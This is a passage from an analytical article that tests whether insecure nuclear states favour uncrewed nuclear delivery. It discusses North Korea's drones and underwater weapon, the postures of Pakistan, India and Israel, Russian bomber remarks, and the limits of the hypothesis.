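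The Haeil is still relevant to the hypothesis, because it is odd that a country with plenty of missiles would want it. One explanation is that Pyongyang expects American and South Korean missile defences to improve and wants a weapon that can bypass them, which is the kind of insecurity Horowitz and colleagues had in mind. Another is that announcing the weapon is easy and alarms North Korea's neighbours, whether or not it works. Either way, the Haeil is a long-range torpedo that does not return, and North Korea's leaders would give up control of it at launch, as they would with a missile.

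North Korea also has aerial drones, but it has not claimed that they carry nuclear weapons. In July 2023 it showed two that closely resemble the American Global Hawk and Reaper, and in March 2025 Kim Jong Un inspected a large reconnaissance drone and watched tests of small attack drones that state media said used artificial intelligence. The resemblance does not show that North Korea has copied the American drones' electronics, and the Global Hawk's long flights depend on satellite links that North Korea is not known to have. Horowitz and colleagues mention a speculative 2016 press report that the country might use drones to scatter radioactive material over the South, which would cause contamination but no nuclear explosion.

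In December 2022 five small North Korean drones crossed into South Korea. One flew close to the presidential office in Seoul, and the South Korean air force failed to shoot any of them down. The drones were about two metres across, far too small to carry a nuclear warhead. But Seoul lies within about 50 kilometres of the border, so a somewhat larger aircraft would not need much range or endurance to threaten it. If North Korea puts a nuclear weapon on a drone, a short one-way flight seems more likely than a patrol, because it would need no satellites, tankers or safe landing.

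### Pakistan, India and Israel

Scharre told Discover that Pakistan and India, like North Korea, are more vulnerable than the United States and might therefore think differently about nuclear drones. Neither Pakistan nor India has announced one. Pakistan has focused on truck-mounted missiles, cruise missiles for its fighters and a submarine-launched cruise missile that it first tested in 2017. India has longer-range ballistic missiles, nuclear-capable fighters and missile submarines, the first of which completed a patrol in 2018.

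India and Pakistan both have the technical means to experiment with uncrewed nuclear delivery. Pakistan has bought armed drones from China, according to CNAS, and India agreed in 2024 to buy 31 large drones from the United States. But outside analysts generally believe that in peacetime Pakistan stores its warheads apart from the missiles that would carry them. India did the same for many years, and its submarines, which are an exception to that practice, have crews. A government reluctant to leave a warhead on a parked missile is unlikely to send one up on an aircraft with nobody aboard.

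Israel is the more telling example. It has never confirmed having nuclear weapons, though almost every specialist thinks it does. It has very little territory in which to hide them, so it should fear a first strike. It also knows more about drones than nearly any other country, and CNAS credits it with over 60 per cent of the world's military drone exports across three decades. If insecurity and technical skill were enough to make a state build a nuclear drone, Israel should have been the first to do so.

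As far as outsiders can tell, Israel bought submarines instead. Its German-built boats are widely thought to carry nuclear cruise missiles, alongside land-based ballistic missiles and fighters that could drop bombs. A submarine can hide its weapons for weeks, which protects them from attack while a trained crew keeps custody of them. Submarines are also very expensive, and Germany paid part of the bill, so a poorer or more isolated state could not easily do the same. Israel is secretive enough that it could have a programme nobody has discovered.

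### Does the pattern fit?

The table shows how well each country fits the prediction that fear leads states to adopt uncrewed nuclear bombers. The judgements in the middle column are rough because no government publishes its doubts about its own deterrent.

| State | Reason to fear for its second strike | Uncrewed nuclear bomber |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Weak | Required the B-21 to allow uncrewed flight, but officials want crews on nuclear missions |
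| Russia | Weak by numbers, stronger in its leaders' eyes | Generals' predictions for about 2040 |
| China | Moderate and falling | No known plan, though it has very large drones |
| India | Moderate | No known plan |
| Israel | Moderate, reduced by submarines | No known plan |
| Pakistan | Fairly strong | No known plan |
| North Korea | Strong | No known plan, but it claims a one-way underwater weapon |

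The idea that less secure nuclear states favor uncrewed delivery fits bombers poorly. The three states closest to having an optionally crewed bomber, or at least discussing one, are those with the largest arsenals. The states with the most to fear have chosen missiles, submarines or both. Money and engineering explain this better than fear does, because only a few countries can build a large long-range aircraft, and they can also afford safer ways of protecting their weapons.

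The evidence better supports the broader version of the hypothesis, in which insecure states accept more automation somewhere in their nuclear forces. North Korea's law on automatic retaliation and its underwater drone fit this version, as does Chinese interest in automated warning. But these are only a few cases, and in two of them the evidence is a government's own boasting or an outsider's interpretation of its motives.

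Russia is harder to fit to the hypothesis because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, with missiles on trucks and in submarines that no enemy could be confident of destroying all at once. Yet Bendett (2021), in *Advanced military technology in Russia*, describes its newest nuclear-capable weapons as a way to get through current and future American missile defences and guarantee a second strike. Horowitz and colleagues likewise write that Russian leaders fear a combination of those defences and precise conventional missiles. On this reading, Russia fits the hypothesis because its leaders feel insecure, even though it is not a weak nuclear power.

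Rescuing the hypothesis this way makes it impossible to disprove, because it assumes that any state that automates must have felt insecure. To test it, a researcher would need to measure a government's fears separately, for example from what its leaders said about missile defence before they ordered the weapon, and then compare that government with equally fearful ones that did not order one. By that standard, Israel and Pakistan are evidence against the narrow prediction, and Russia at best partly supports it.

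The Russian remarks may also have more ordinary explanations. Zhikharev made his about a year and a half after Robert Gates announced an American bomber that could fly without a crew, and he may not have wanted his own service to seem behind. Commanders of bomber forces everywhere also have an interest in promising a new bomber. Neither motive has much to do with a first strike, and either would lead officers to talk about a new bomber long before one existed.

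Hardware would be easier to judge. A state that planned to carry nuclear weapons on a drone that returns to base would probably have to build guarded warhead storage at a drone base, practise loading with dummy weapons, and fly the aircraft for long periods with a backup to its satellite link. Satellites can photograph the storage and sometimes the loading practice. Nobody has publicly reported either at Malan, the base with the most suitable aircraft outside the United States.
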